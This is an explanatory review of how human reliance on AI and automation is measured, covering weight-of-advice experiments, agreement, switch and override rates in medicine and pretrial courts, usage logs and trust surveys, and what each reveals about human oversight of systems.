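# How reliance on AI is measured: weight of advice, override rates, usage logs and self-report

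## What reliance means and how it came to be measured in four ways

Reliance on an AI system means letting its output shape what one believes or does. A driver relies on a navigation app when taking the turn it suggests, and a student relies on a chatbot when believing its explanation of how a diode works. Psychologists, engineers, software companies and pollsters all try to measure reliance, usually in one of four ways. They record how far a person's estimate moves towards the system's advice, how often the person follows or overrides its recommendations, how much the person uses it, or how much the person says they trust it.

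These numbers can support opposite conclusions about the same group of people. Stack Overflow (2026), which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 30,900 technologists and reported that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Of the 14,304 who answered a question about trust, 6.6% trusted AI for a wide range of work, including important decisions. A journalist could conclude from the first figure that programmers rely heavily on AI, or from the second that they barely rely on it.

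The accompanying blog post, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), gives hours of use for people who use AI daily, so the 80% probably leaves out everyone who uses it less often. The hours are also the respondents' own estimates. The largest group (48%) trusted AI when they could easily verify its output. Stack Overflow counts them among the 87% with some level of trust, up from 31% a year earlier, but the answer options seem to have changed in between. The 87% can also include both programmers who check every line before accepting it and those who check nothing.

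### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on automation. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose if the agent fails. The agent can be a machine or another person. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a guide to the field's instruments, adopts the same definition and adds that both conditions matter, because someone who already knows that the answer is right, or who loses nothing if it is wrong, does not need trust.

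Lee and See place trust in a sequence taken from social psychology. A person's beliefs about a system, for instance that it has usually been right, shape an attitude, which is trust. Trust shapes the person's intention to use the system for the job at hand, and if circumstances allow, that intention leads to the behaviour called reliance. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether the operator relies on it.

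Other authors define trust differently. Some define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is an intention, and others as the vulnerable state itself, which results from an action already taken. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 1995 definition by Wickens in which a pilot's trust includes both the pilot's beliefs about the automation and behaviour towards it. A researcher who uses that definition cannot ask whether trust leads to reliance, because the definition already includes reliance in trust.

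Lee and See count only behaviour as reliance. The broader sense, which includes belief, suits chatbots better because people often simply believe an answer. Reliance in this sense is also harder to observe. Conversation records show what users type next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they reveal little about private beliefs and later decisions.

Trust and reliance do not always go together when students look for help. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science about where they go for help. One called AI "terrible at math" but relied on it anyway when stuck at two in the morning, because nothing else was available. Another trusted the teaching assistants to know the subject but did not ask them, not wanting to bother them. Lee and See's operator who runs out of time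 is a similar case, trusting a machine but not relying on it.

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently, with trust following from judgements of competence, and reliance from convenience and the fear of looking foolish. Eight interviews are too few to support that conclusion. The researchers also measured both through comparative judgements and stated preferences, so the students' "high reliance" on AI was reported, not observed. The interviews do establish that trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. The same may happen where more is at stake. Eckhardt and colleagues imagine a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, after a bad experience with it. The judge might still base a sentence on the score, either because there is no alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility.

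### Four research traditions

Each of the four measures developed in a field with its own practical question, where researchers could observe only part of the interaction between a person and a machine.

Weight of advice comes from psychologists' experiments on how much people listen to one another. In the usual experiment, which Eckhardt and colleagues trace to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995, a "judge" estimates some quantity, sees an "advisor's" estimate, and then gives a final estimate. Weight of advice is how far the judge moves towards the advisor's estimate, as a share of the distance between that estimate and the judge's first one. An AI system can take the advisor's place without any change to the procedure. The experimenter can see how the judge's estimate changed after the advice, but the task is artificial. It needs a numerical answer and a single piece of advice, and people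 must write down their own view before they see the machine's, which few of them do at work.

Human factors research, the study of how people operate machines, began with accidents and near-accidents in cockpits and control rooms. The operator of an automatic system can let it run or take over, and can heed or ignore a warning. In Eckhardt and colleagues' simplest example, a light comes on when a conveyor belt overheats, and an operator who relies on the light steps in immediately. Clinical informatics, the study of computing in medicine, involves the same choice when hospital software flags a prescription and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. Researchers in both fields therefore count how often people follow or override the system.

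Such a count usually leaves out the person's initial judgement, so a doctor who would have changed the prescription anyway looks the same in the record as one who changed it because of the warning. Eckhardt and colleagues report that some researchers treat every decision that matches the AI's advice as reliance, while others count a match only if the person at first disagreed. Lee and See simplify by describing automation as something people switch on or off, but concede that reliance is often more graded.

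Information systems research, which studies how organisations take up software, began with managers' worry about whether employees would use the systems their companies had bought. It therefore usually measures use, counted in logins, hours or requests, and now also in chatbot messages or tasks given to an AI agent. Usage logs can cover thousands of people for months without interrupting them, but they do not show what people did with the output. Use also loses its value as a measure once nearly everyone is a user. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, cite annual surveys of British undergraduates in which the share using AI for something rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025 and 95% in 2026. They argue that knowing a student uses AI no longer helps distinguish someone who weighs each suggestion from someone who hands in the output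 largely unread.

Survey researchers ask people directly, which suits an attitude such as trust because nobody can observe it directly. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, one of the first instruments, from 1966, dealt with how audiences judged a speaker's character. Questionnaires about trust between people became common in the 1970s and 1980s, and research on trust in automation began in earnest during the 1980s and early 1990s. Surveys can also cover a whole country. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

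In their poll, users also judged their own conduct, which is different from reporting an attitude. Among users, 39% agreed that they were growing overly dependent on these models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. People may be poor judges of this, because how dependent they feel may not match how much they check.

Research on AI drew on all of these fields at once, and its terms became inconsistent. Eckhardt and colleagues call the state of the research "rather chaotic and unstructured". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that some researchers use "demonstrated trust" for the act of accepting advice, which others call reliance. The same term can also refer to different things in different papers. Raees and Papangelis looked for studies that objectively measured whether people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, and they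 kept 22 of 729 search results. Their strict criteria excluded studies that had counted only agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Still, papers on reliance often don't show whether the reliance was wise.

### Three tests of a measure

A construct is the quality a researcher wants to measure, and an operational definition is the procedure that turns it into a number. Reliance is a construct, and "the share of drug warnings that doctors in this hospital overrode in March" is an operational definition of one side of it. Researchers always need to defend the step from construct to definition. Psychologists have argued about how to do this since *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addressed tests for qualities that nobody can observe directly. Three checks from that tradition matter here.

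Measures of the same thing should agree. Agreement is more convincing when the methods differ, since two questionnaires with nearly identical items will agree partly because of their wording. If reliance is a single quality, people whose estimates move far towards an AI's advice should also use the AI often, rarely override it and say they trust it.

A measure of reliance should also be distinguishable from measures of other things. The agreement rate, meaning the share of final decisions that match the AI's output, can fail this test. A skilled radiologist and an accurate program will agree on most scans because both are right, so a high rate may reflect the radiologist's skill more than reliance. Hours of use may reflect a heavy workload or a manager's orders. For questionnaires, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of instruments for generative AI, recommends keeping reliance, trust and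 dependency separate, since a person can score high on one without the others.

Hossain and Nawmi argue that when a student writes an essay with a chatbot, there is no single recommendation to accept or reject and no correct answer to score it against, so reliance is better understood as several kinds of behaviour than as an amount. In answers from 382 American undergraduates to their 20-item questionnaire, critical evaluation of the AI's output and wholesale dependence on it were distinct factors. This is some evidence against measuring reliance on a single scale from low to high. However, the students were describing their own behaviour, and essay writing is an unusually open-ended task. The older counts still apply where a system gives a definite recommendation, as a drug warning does.

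Finally, a measure should predict what it ought to predict. In the procedure Cronbach and Meehl describe, the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same people, and calculates the correlation. The choice of outcome matters a lot. One three-item trust scale that *Beyond AI Literacy* covers predicted people's intention to rely on an AI system. In Lee and See's sequence, intention is one step short of actual reliance, and it is further still from relying on the system only when it is right.

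A measure can fail one of these checks and pass another. For example, override rates might be unrelated to stated trust, but one of the two might still predict which nurses will spot a wrong dose.

### Oversight

Oversight here means that an organisation gives a person the job of noticing and stopping a system's errors. A pilot watching an autopilot has that job, and so does a programmer who reviews an AI agent's code before it goes live. The judge in an advice experiment, by contrast, only wants a good estimate. An overseer can accept nearly all of the system's output and still do the job well, as long as the few outputs they reject are the ones with errors.

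Lee and See open their review with two failures of oversight. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the plane into a crash. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A usage log of that voyage would have recorded steady use of the system, and the override count would have been zero. Both measures would have been much the same on a voyage where the navigation worked and the crew was right to leave it alone. A questionnaire might have found that the officers trusted the equipment on either voyage.

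Two questions remain. The first is whether the four measures capture the same thing, in which case an employer or a regulator could use whichever is cheapest to collect. The second is which of them, if any, is relevant to oversight. A measure of reliance is useful to someone choosing or checking overseers only to the extent that it helps predict the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the overseer detects and stops.

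## Weight of advice: how far an estimate moves

Weight of advice comes from the two-step judge-advisor experiment, in which participants record an initial judgement before they see any advice.

### The experiment and the formula

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran a typical weight-of-advice experiment with 202 participants. Participants looked at a photograph of a person, guessed the person's weight and rated their confidence in the guess. They then saw advice that the weight was 163 pounds, and guessed again. Those whose second guess was accurate entered a raffle for a $10 bonus, which gave participants some reason to use good advice. The person weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was nearly exact.

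The formula for the measure is:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If someone first says 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 112, they have moved 12 of the 40 units towards the advice, so the weight is 12/40, or 0.30. A weight of 0 means they kept their first answer, and 1 means they adopted the advice. The final answer here is a mixture of 30% advice and 70% initial judgement, since 0.30 × 140 + 0.70 × 100 = 112.

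For a choice such as "tumour" or "no tumour", where there is no distance to cover, researchers use the switch rate instead.

The ratio goes back to *Taking advice*, in which Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to different levels on a judgement task and then offered them advice. Participants took more advice from advisors with more experience than they had, and the amount depended on the size of the gap. In *Receiving other people's advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the advisor's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. More knowledgeable people discounted the advice more. Taking advice improved accuracy, though by less than it could have.

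Logg and colleagues applied the measure to algorithms. Everyone in their photograph experiment received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Both descriptions were true, because the number was the average of 415 earlier guesses. The team found similar gaps when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how one stranger would rate another as a date (0.38 against 0.26). The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice.

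Because the advice was identical in both groups, its accuracy cannot explain the gap. The comparison with human advice also guards against the common mistake of treating a low weight as evidence of aversion to algorithms. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.3 may give other people's advice the same weight or less.

### How much weight people give to advice

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The mean weight was 0.39. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advisor's estimate when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. When Bailey and colleagues tested several influences together, only this description had an independent effect. Participants' age, sex and culture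 made no detectable difference.

The mean of 0.39 is a poor guess at how much weight people now give to a chatbot, because much of the evidence concerns human advisors and the main literature search dates from early 2020. The figure isn't stable for human advice either. Chance differences between samples explained less than 1% of the variation in results, and the rest came from differences between studies and between conditions within them. For example, when participants knew nothing about the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, which would mean the true mean is below 0.39.

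Outside the laboratory the weight can be higher. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, analysed five seasons of a Norwegian television show in which contestants estimate such things as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and can win up to about $10,000. The 49 contestants asked for advice on 147 of their estimates and gave it a mean weight of 0.58. The prize money may have raised the weight, but so may the fact that contestants chose to ask for advice and often faced their advisors in the studio. Løhre and Halkjelsvik also cite an experiment by Pálfi and colleagues in which general practitioners estimated the chance that a patient had cancer, saw an algorithm's estimate, and revised their own. The mean weight was 0.54, although the patients were fictional and nothing was at stake.

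### When half is the right weight

Psychologists usually say that people give advice too little weight, and the standard they have in mind is 0.5. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, show where that number comes from. They assume that neither the judge nor the advisor tends to err in one direction, that their errors are independent, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. Each person's accuracy is then described by an error variance, the average of their squared errors, and the most accurate mixture of the two estimates uses this weight:

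best weight of advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. Errors in opposite directions then partly cancel, and averaging halves the error variance. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 0.75.

When the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, a weight somewhat below the ideal 0.5 still achieves most of the possible reduction in error. A judge who wrongly believes that the advisor's error variance is three times their own will give the advice a weight of 0.25, and the error variance still falls by 37.5%, compared with 50% at the ideal weight. At a constant weight of 0.39, it falls by 48%. Egocentric discounting of the size that Bailey and colleagues report would therefore do almost no harm if everyone moved 39% of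 the way every time.

The best weight is higher when the advisor is much more accurate than the judge. If an AI system's typical error is a third the size of the judge's, the judge's error variance is nine times as large, and the best weight on the system's advice is 0.9. A judge who averages the two estimates ends up with 2.5 times the system's error variance, and would do better to copy its answer. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that this is the usual situation in statistical prediction. Models tend to beat unaided people at it, and people tend to make the models' predictions worse by adjusting them too much.

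The benchmark also rises when the advice is itself an average. In Løhre and Halkjelsvik's example, the advice combines four independent people's estimates, so the judge must give it a weight of 0.8 to treat all five people, including the judge, equally. By that reasoning, even the weight of 0.45 in the photograph experiment was much too low, since the advice combined 415 guesses. Averaging helps less when the judge's estimate and the advice share an error, for instance when both are too high. On the game show, contestants would have gained almost nothing by averaging.

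All these benchmarks concern accuracy over many cases, but an overseer has to deal with the few in which the system fails. Suppose a judge rightly gives an excellent system a weight of 0.9, and a data-entry fault makes it output 200 when the true value is 100. If the judge's initial estimate is 100, the final estimate will be 190. To catch the error, the judge would have to give that output almost no weight, which would hardly change their mean weight over hundreds of cases.

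### Where the ratio breaks down

The formula divides by the distance between the advice and the initial judgement, which causes trouble when the distance is small. In each of these cases the person starts at 100:

| Advice | Final judgement | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 112 | 0.30 |
| 140 | 105 | 0.125 |
| 102 | 105 | 2.5 |
| 102 | 99 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 105 | undefined |

Weight of advice divides how far a person moves by the distance between their initial judgement and the advice, so a move of five units towards the advice scores 0.125 if the advice was 40 units away and 2.5 if it was two units away. If the advice equals the initial judgement, the formula divides by zero, and researchers have to leave the case out.

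Advice close to a person's first answer can make them more confident even when it doesn't change their estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, asked 27 students to estimate 60 distances between European capitals. A computer generated the advice by adding or subtracting 5% to 75% of each student's first answer. When the advice was closest, students kept their first answer about 80% of the time, which gives a weight of 0. They also became more confident in it. The gain in confidence shrank as the advice moved further away and disappeared at a distance of about 35% to 40%.

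A weight of 0 can mean that someone dismissed the advice or took it as confirmation. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, distinguish between revising a best guess and revising the probabilities assigned to all the possible answers. Weight of advice measures only the first. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the system and feels surer of it after seeing its advice would score 0 or be excluded from the data.

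The distance between the advice and the initial judgement also complicates comparisons between people. Yaniv found that weight falls as this distance grows. Schultze and colleagues used finer steps and found that weight first rises steeply and then declines slowly. An expert whose first answers are usually close to a good system's output may therefore get a lower mean weight than a novice who starts further away, because of distance alone.

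Values below 0 or above 1 are less of a problem in practice, because they make up fewer than 5% of cases, according to Schultze and colleagues. Researchers either drop them or, as Logg and colleagues did, replace them with the nearest limit. Replacement treats someone who overshot the advice, with a weight of 2.5 for example, as having adopted it, and someone who moved away from the advice, with a weight of −0.5, as having ignored it. Bailey and colleagues point out that raising negative values to 0 pushes the average up. For example, two people at −0.5 and 0.5 have a mean weight of 0, but replacing −0.5 with 0 raises the mean to 0.25. In a study of a system that people distrust, this would hide some of the evidence of distrust.

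A more serious defect is that very different behaviour can produce the same mean. The mean is 0.39 if everyone moves 39% of the way, but also if 39% of people adopt the advice fully and 61% ignore it. Real data usually contain some of both. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a distribution with three peaks, at 0, at 1 and in between. Bednarik and Schultze cite four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which people chose either their own answer or the adviser's outright in nearly half of cases, averaged the two in about a fifth, and combined them in some other proportion in the rest. Individuals also had different habits, so Schultze and colleagues (2018) call the average participant a "poor model" of how any one person takes advice.

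Judges with the same mean weight of advice can differ greatly in accuracy. As calculated above, a judge who is as good as the advisor and always moves 39% of the way cuts the error variance by 48%. An equally good judge who adopts the advice in a random 39% of cases and ignores it in the rest does not reduce the variance at all, because each final answer is still a single estimate, either the judge's or the advisor's. The mean is even less informative about oversight, because a person who adopts some outputs and rejects the rest may have rejected exactly the faulty ones or exactly the sound ones.

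### Two repairs

Himmelstein and Budescu deal with the mixture by splitting each response into two steps. First the person declines the advice, adopts it or compromises. Anyone who compromises then decides how far to move. Their statistical model, called a dual-hurdle model, estimates the probability of each of the three options and, for the compromises, a distribution of weights between 0 and 1. The two steps combine into the familiar mean:

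mean weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × mean weight among those who compromise

If 10% adopt the advice, 40% decline it and 50% compromise with a mean weight of 0.58, the overall mean is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.39. A group in which 39% adopt and nobody compromises has the same mean, but the model distinguishes the two. It can also show which step an influence acts on. Himmelstein and Budescu found, in data from Logg and colleagues, that the label "algorithm" made people more likely to adopt the advice outright but did not explain how far they moved when they compromised. The higher mean for algorithms therefore reflects more people adopting the advice outright, which would carry any error in it into their final answers.

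In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 meta-analysis, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. People most often compromised between their own estimate and the advice, and relatively rarely adopted the advice in full. A typical mean therefore reflects many people moving part of the way more than a split between those who copy the advice and those who ignore it. However, studies and individuals varied widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised, so researchers can't safely infer the pattern in a new study from its mean.

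The dual-hurdle model still starts from the ratio, so it inherits the trouble with small distances. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, avoid the division altogether. They estimate the weight from all the answers at once with a regression, which Rebholz (2023) set out on a conference poster in essentially this form:

final = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial + error

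The weight *w* has a part common to everyone, a part for each person and a part for each task. Researchers can add other parts, such as one for whether the advice came from an algorithm. Statisticians call a model that combines common and individual parts "mixed-effects". The error term accounts for variation in people's answers that is unrelated to the advice.

In two rows of the table, one person moved 12 units when the advice was 40 away, and another moved 5 when it was 2 away. Their ratios are 0.30 and 2.5, with a mean of 1.4, or 0.65 if the second is capped at 1. A simple regression without the individual terms fits a single weight to both moves and gives about 0.31. The second case hardly affects this result, because when the advice is only two units away, almost any weight predicts nearly the same final answer. A case where the advice equals the first estimate can also stay in the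 data, though it adds no information about the weight.

Rebholz and colleagues used the method to reanalyse an experiment in which Logg and colleagues had compared national security professionals with laypeople. The laypeople again gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from humans. The professionals gave advice less weight overall and did not favour either source. The main finding on algorithms therefore does not depend on the ratio. But a regression weight is still an average, and *w* = 0.39 can come from a person who moves 39% of the way each time or from one who copies the advice in some cases and ignores it in others. Measuring both how much weight people give advice and how they give it requires both corrections, and therefore the initial judgement, the advice and the final judgement for every case.

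### Whether a revised answer shows a changed belief

People can revise their answers for reasons other than a change of belief, so a weight of 0.30 may not mean that their belief moved 30% of the way to the advice. In Harvey and Fischer's experiment, even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. People seem less likely to take an AI's advice out of politeness, but participants may still feel that the experimenter expects them to use it. *Taking advice* also reports that experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as sharing responsibility. A judge who relies on a risk score partly to pass on the blame, as in the COMPAS example, would also have a higher weight of advice.

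People's estimates can also move towards a number that hasn't persuaded them, an effect known as anchoring. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants moved towards advice they had been told was useless. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for participants who used the advice on purpose.

Collins argues that researchers are too quick to call it anchoring when people follow an AI. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, participants learned from the instructions and practice questions that an AI was 85% accurate. It was much less accurate on the test questions, and where it was wrong, participants did worse than people without its help. Collins argues that it was still sensible for participants to follow the AI, given the evidence they had of its accuracy. His objection does not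 apply to the experiments on useless advice, where participants had no good reason to think the advice was accurate.

Anchoring may also cause judge-advisor experiments to understate the influence of AI in ordinary use. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) argue that people who already hold an opinion weigh other people's advice in a biased way. These experiments make everyone form and record an opinion before seeing the advice, which may tie them to it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question has no earlier opinion to hold on to.

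People may also change their answer just because they have thought about it again. To measure this, researchers can randomly assign some participants to a control group that answers, reconsiders and answers again without seeing any advice, then calculate how far this group moved towards the advice the others saw. The control group may well drift towards the advice if it is close to the truth. If people with advice move 30% of the way and the control group moves 10%, the advice accounts for only 20 of the 30 percentage points.

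In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) analyzed answers from 189 students who estimated distances between European capitals, including a control group that answered twice without advice. Among students with advice, the mean error fell from about 47% of the true distance on the first answer to 43% on the second. The control group's mean error stayed at about 70%, so added reflection does not explain the improvement among students with advice.

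Researchers cannot use a control group that gets no advice to separate belief from politeness or from anchoring on the advice, because politeness and anchoring occur only when there is advice. To separate them, a researcher has to vary the advice itself, for example by telling one group that the advice is worthless. To test whether recording a first answer makes people change their estimates less, the researcher needs another group that sees the advice before answering.

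Comparison with the control group also showed an effect of advice that weight of advice does not measure. Students who had received advice on earlier distances gave better first answers on later ones. Their final answers were 28 percentage points better than the control group's, but only 5 of those points came from moving towards the advice on the question at hand. The rest, roughly 83% of the benefit, was already present in their first answers. In a second experiment, in which students estimated the weights of small objects, this share was 84% for those with the best advisor. Students with a very poor advisor did not improve, though their first answers were not significantly worse than the control group's.

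These improvements are better evidence of changed beliefs than a revised answer is, because the students had not yet seen advice on the new question. But the formula treats every initial judgement as the person's own. Someone who has worked with an AI system for months may have learned to think so much like it that their first answer already matches its output, which makes their weight of advice undefined.

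## Agreement, switching and overriding: whether people follow the recommendation

When a decision has only a few options, such as whether to prescribe a drug or release a defendant before trial, researchers use four rates to measure how often people end up with the system's answer.

### Four rates and their denominators

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the AI's output | all decisions |
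| Match rate | initial judgements that match the AI's output | all decisions |
| Switch rate | changes to the AI's answer | decisions where the initial judgement differed from the AI's output |
| Override rate | recommendations that the person rejects or changes | all recommendations |

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024), a study of people's confidence in their own answers, uses the agreement and switch rates with these denominators. The match rate and switch rate both require an initial judgement, so only a two-step design yields them. The override rate requires only the recommendation and the final decision. If every case has a recommendation that the person either follows or doesn't, the override rate is 1 minus the agreement rate.

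A final decision can match the AI's output because the person already had that answer and kept it, or because they had another answer and switched. Adding the two gives:

agreement = match + (1 − match) × switch

The formula assumes that nobody abandons their initial answer when the AI gives the same one. If some people do, perhaps because they distrust the AI, the true agreement rate is lower than the formula estimates.

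Suppose two doctors each read 100 scans with the same program. The first doctor's initial judgement matches the program's on 60 scans, and she switches to the program's answer on 14 of the other 40 (35%), so her agreement rate is 74%. The second doctor's initial judgement matches the program's on 85 scans and he never switches, so his agreement rate is 85%. He would have given the same answers without the program, yet he has the higher agreement rate and the lower override rate (15% against 26%).

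In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) asked 112 American participants to guess from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants gave an initial answer, saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. After every decision, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had relied on the model. In 29% of the trials where the final answer matched the model's, the rating was below 3. Ratings of reliance were about 33% higher in trials where people switched than in the rest, while ratings of trust were only 5.5% higher. Papantonis and Belle conclude that switching is the stronger indicator of reliance.

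The 29% is only a rough guide to how often agreement is coincidence, because people may not know what influenced them. Someone may become more confident in an answer because the model agreed with it, but not call that reliance. The switch rate excludes such cases because it covers only initial disagreements, so its denominator is small when people and the model mostly agree. Papantonis and Belle had too few initial disagreements to establish differences in switching between their groups.

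Later results show that agreement rates can be similar even when switch rates differ widely. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from several AIs at once. When three AIs gave the same answer, the agreement rates on three tasks were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.93, but the switch rates were 0.84, 0.56 and 0.63. The formula implies that participants' initial answers matched the AIs' about 80% of the time on every task. The advice could therefore change only about a fifth of the decisions, so a 28-point gap in switching between the first two tasks produced only a 6-point gap in agreement.

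### When the alarm is silent

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system that these rates don't separate. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, means not acting while it is silent. A night guard who runs to the door when the siren goes off is complying, and one who skips the patrol because the siren is quiet is relying.

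In theory, false alarms should weaken compliance, and missed dangers should weaken reliance on silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who followed a target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. These students complied less and followed the target badly while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures, which weakened only reliance on silence.

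An override log would have been badly misleading about the group whose alarm missed some failures. The alarm sounded eight times and the students responded every time, so the log would have shown no overrides. Yet they hardly relied on the alarm. They had learned from the instructions that it would miss some failures, and when it did, they went along with the lack of an alarm only 5% of the time.

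Workplace records have the same gap, because people can only override warnings that appear. Doctors who stop checking for dangerous drug combinations because they assume the software will catch them look the same in the log as doctors who check every prescription. This matters for oversight because a person has to find any errors that the warning system misses.

*Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* brought these ideas into medicine and added two responses, spillover and reactance. Spillover means taking a necessary action without a reminder. In *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022) say that people comply if they are more likely to take a necessary action with the system than without it, and show reactance if they are less likely to. By this definition, someone who would have acted anyway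 is not complying. Compliance and reactance in this sense cannot be measured from an override log alone, because it contains only decisions made with the system.

### What counts as an override

Hospitals have published many override rates for drug-safety alerts. The software checks each prescription, typically against fixed rules, and warns the doctor about a risky dose or combination. Dismissing the warning or leaving the prescription unchanged counts as an override. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put the override rate for drug-interaction alerts at 79.8% in a meta-analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%.

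Doctors can override an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If the doctors did what they said, they followed the advice in those cases and rejected about 37% of all alerts.

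The line between an override and a deferral can also be arbitrary. For a blood-pressure alert, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* counts "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" as an override and "remind me next visit" as a deferral, though both postpone the decision. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* describes automated medicine cabinets, where an override means taking out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order.

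Even within one hospital, the override rate can depend heavily on how an override is defined. In an earlier study of a hospital in Seoul, researchers counted an override whenever the log showed no change to the prescription, and got a rate of 61.9%. At the same hospital, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, also read patients' records and found that many doctors had deleted a prescription after the alert and entered it again later. They counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours, and got a rate of 92.9%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode and the hospital had changed its alert database. But the definition also made a large difference within the 382 cases they reviewed, where the log alone showed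 200 overrides and the fuller review found 355.

In pretrial court decisions, an override is any decision that differs from a risk tool's recommendation. The tool scores how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a crime, and usually recommends an action such as release without bail. New York City's tool recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that recommendation about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that judges in the Bronx and Brooklyn followed release recommendations most often and those on Staten Island least.

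Individual judges differ widely too. In RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people working in the pretrial system, reports that pretrial officers can also override the tool. When an officer has changed the recommendation, a judge who accepts it is agreeing with the officer rather than the tool.

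Hospital and court rates also have different denominators. A doctor has usually entered a prescription before the alert appears, and it appears only if the software flags a problem. Doctors and software therefore disagree at first in every alert, and the share of alerts that doctors accept is close to a switch rate. Judges see the recommendation before deciding, even when they would have made the same decision without it, so the share they follow is an agreement rate. If doctors overrode 80% of drug alerts and judges overrode 30% of a risk tool's recommendations, that would not show that judges rely more on their software than doctors do.

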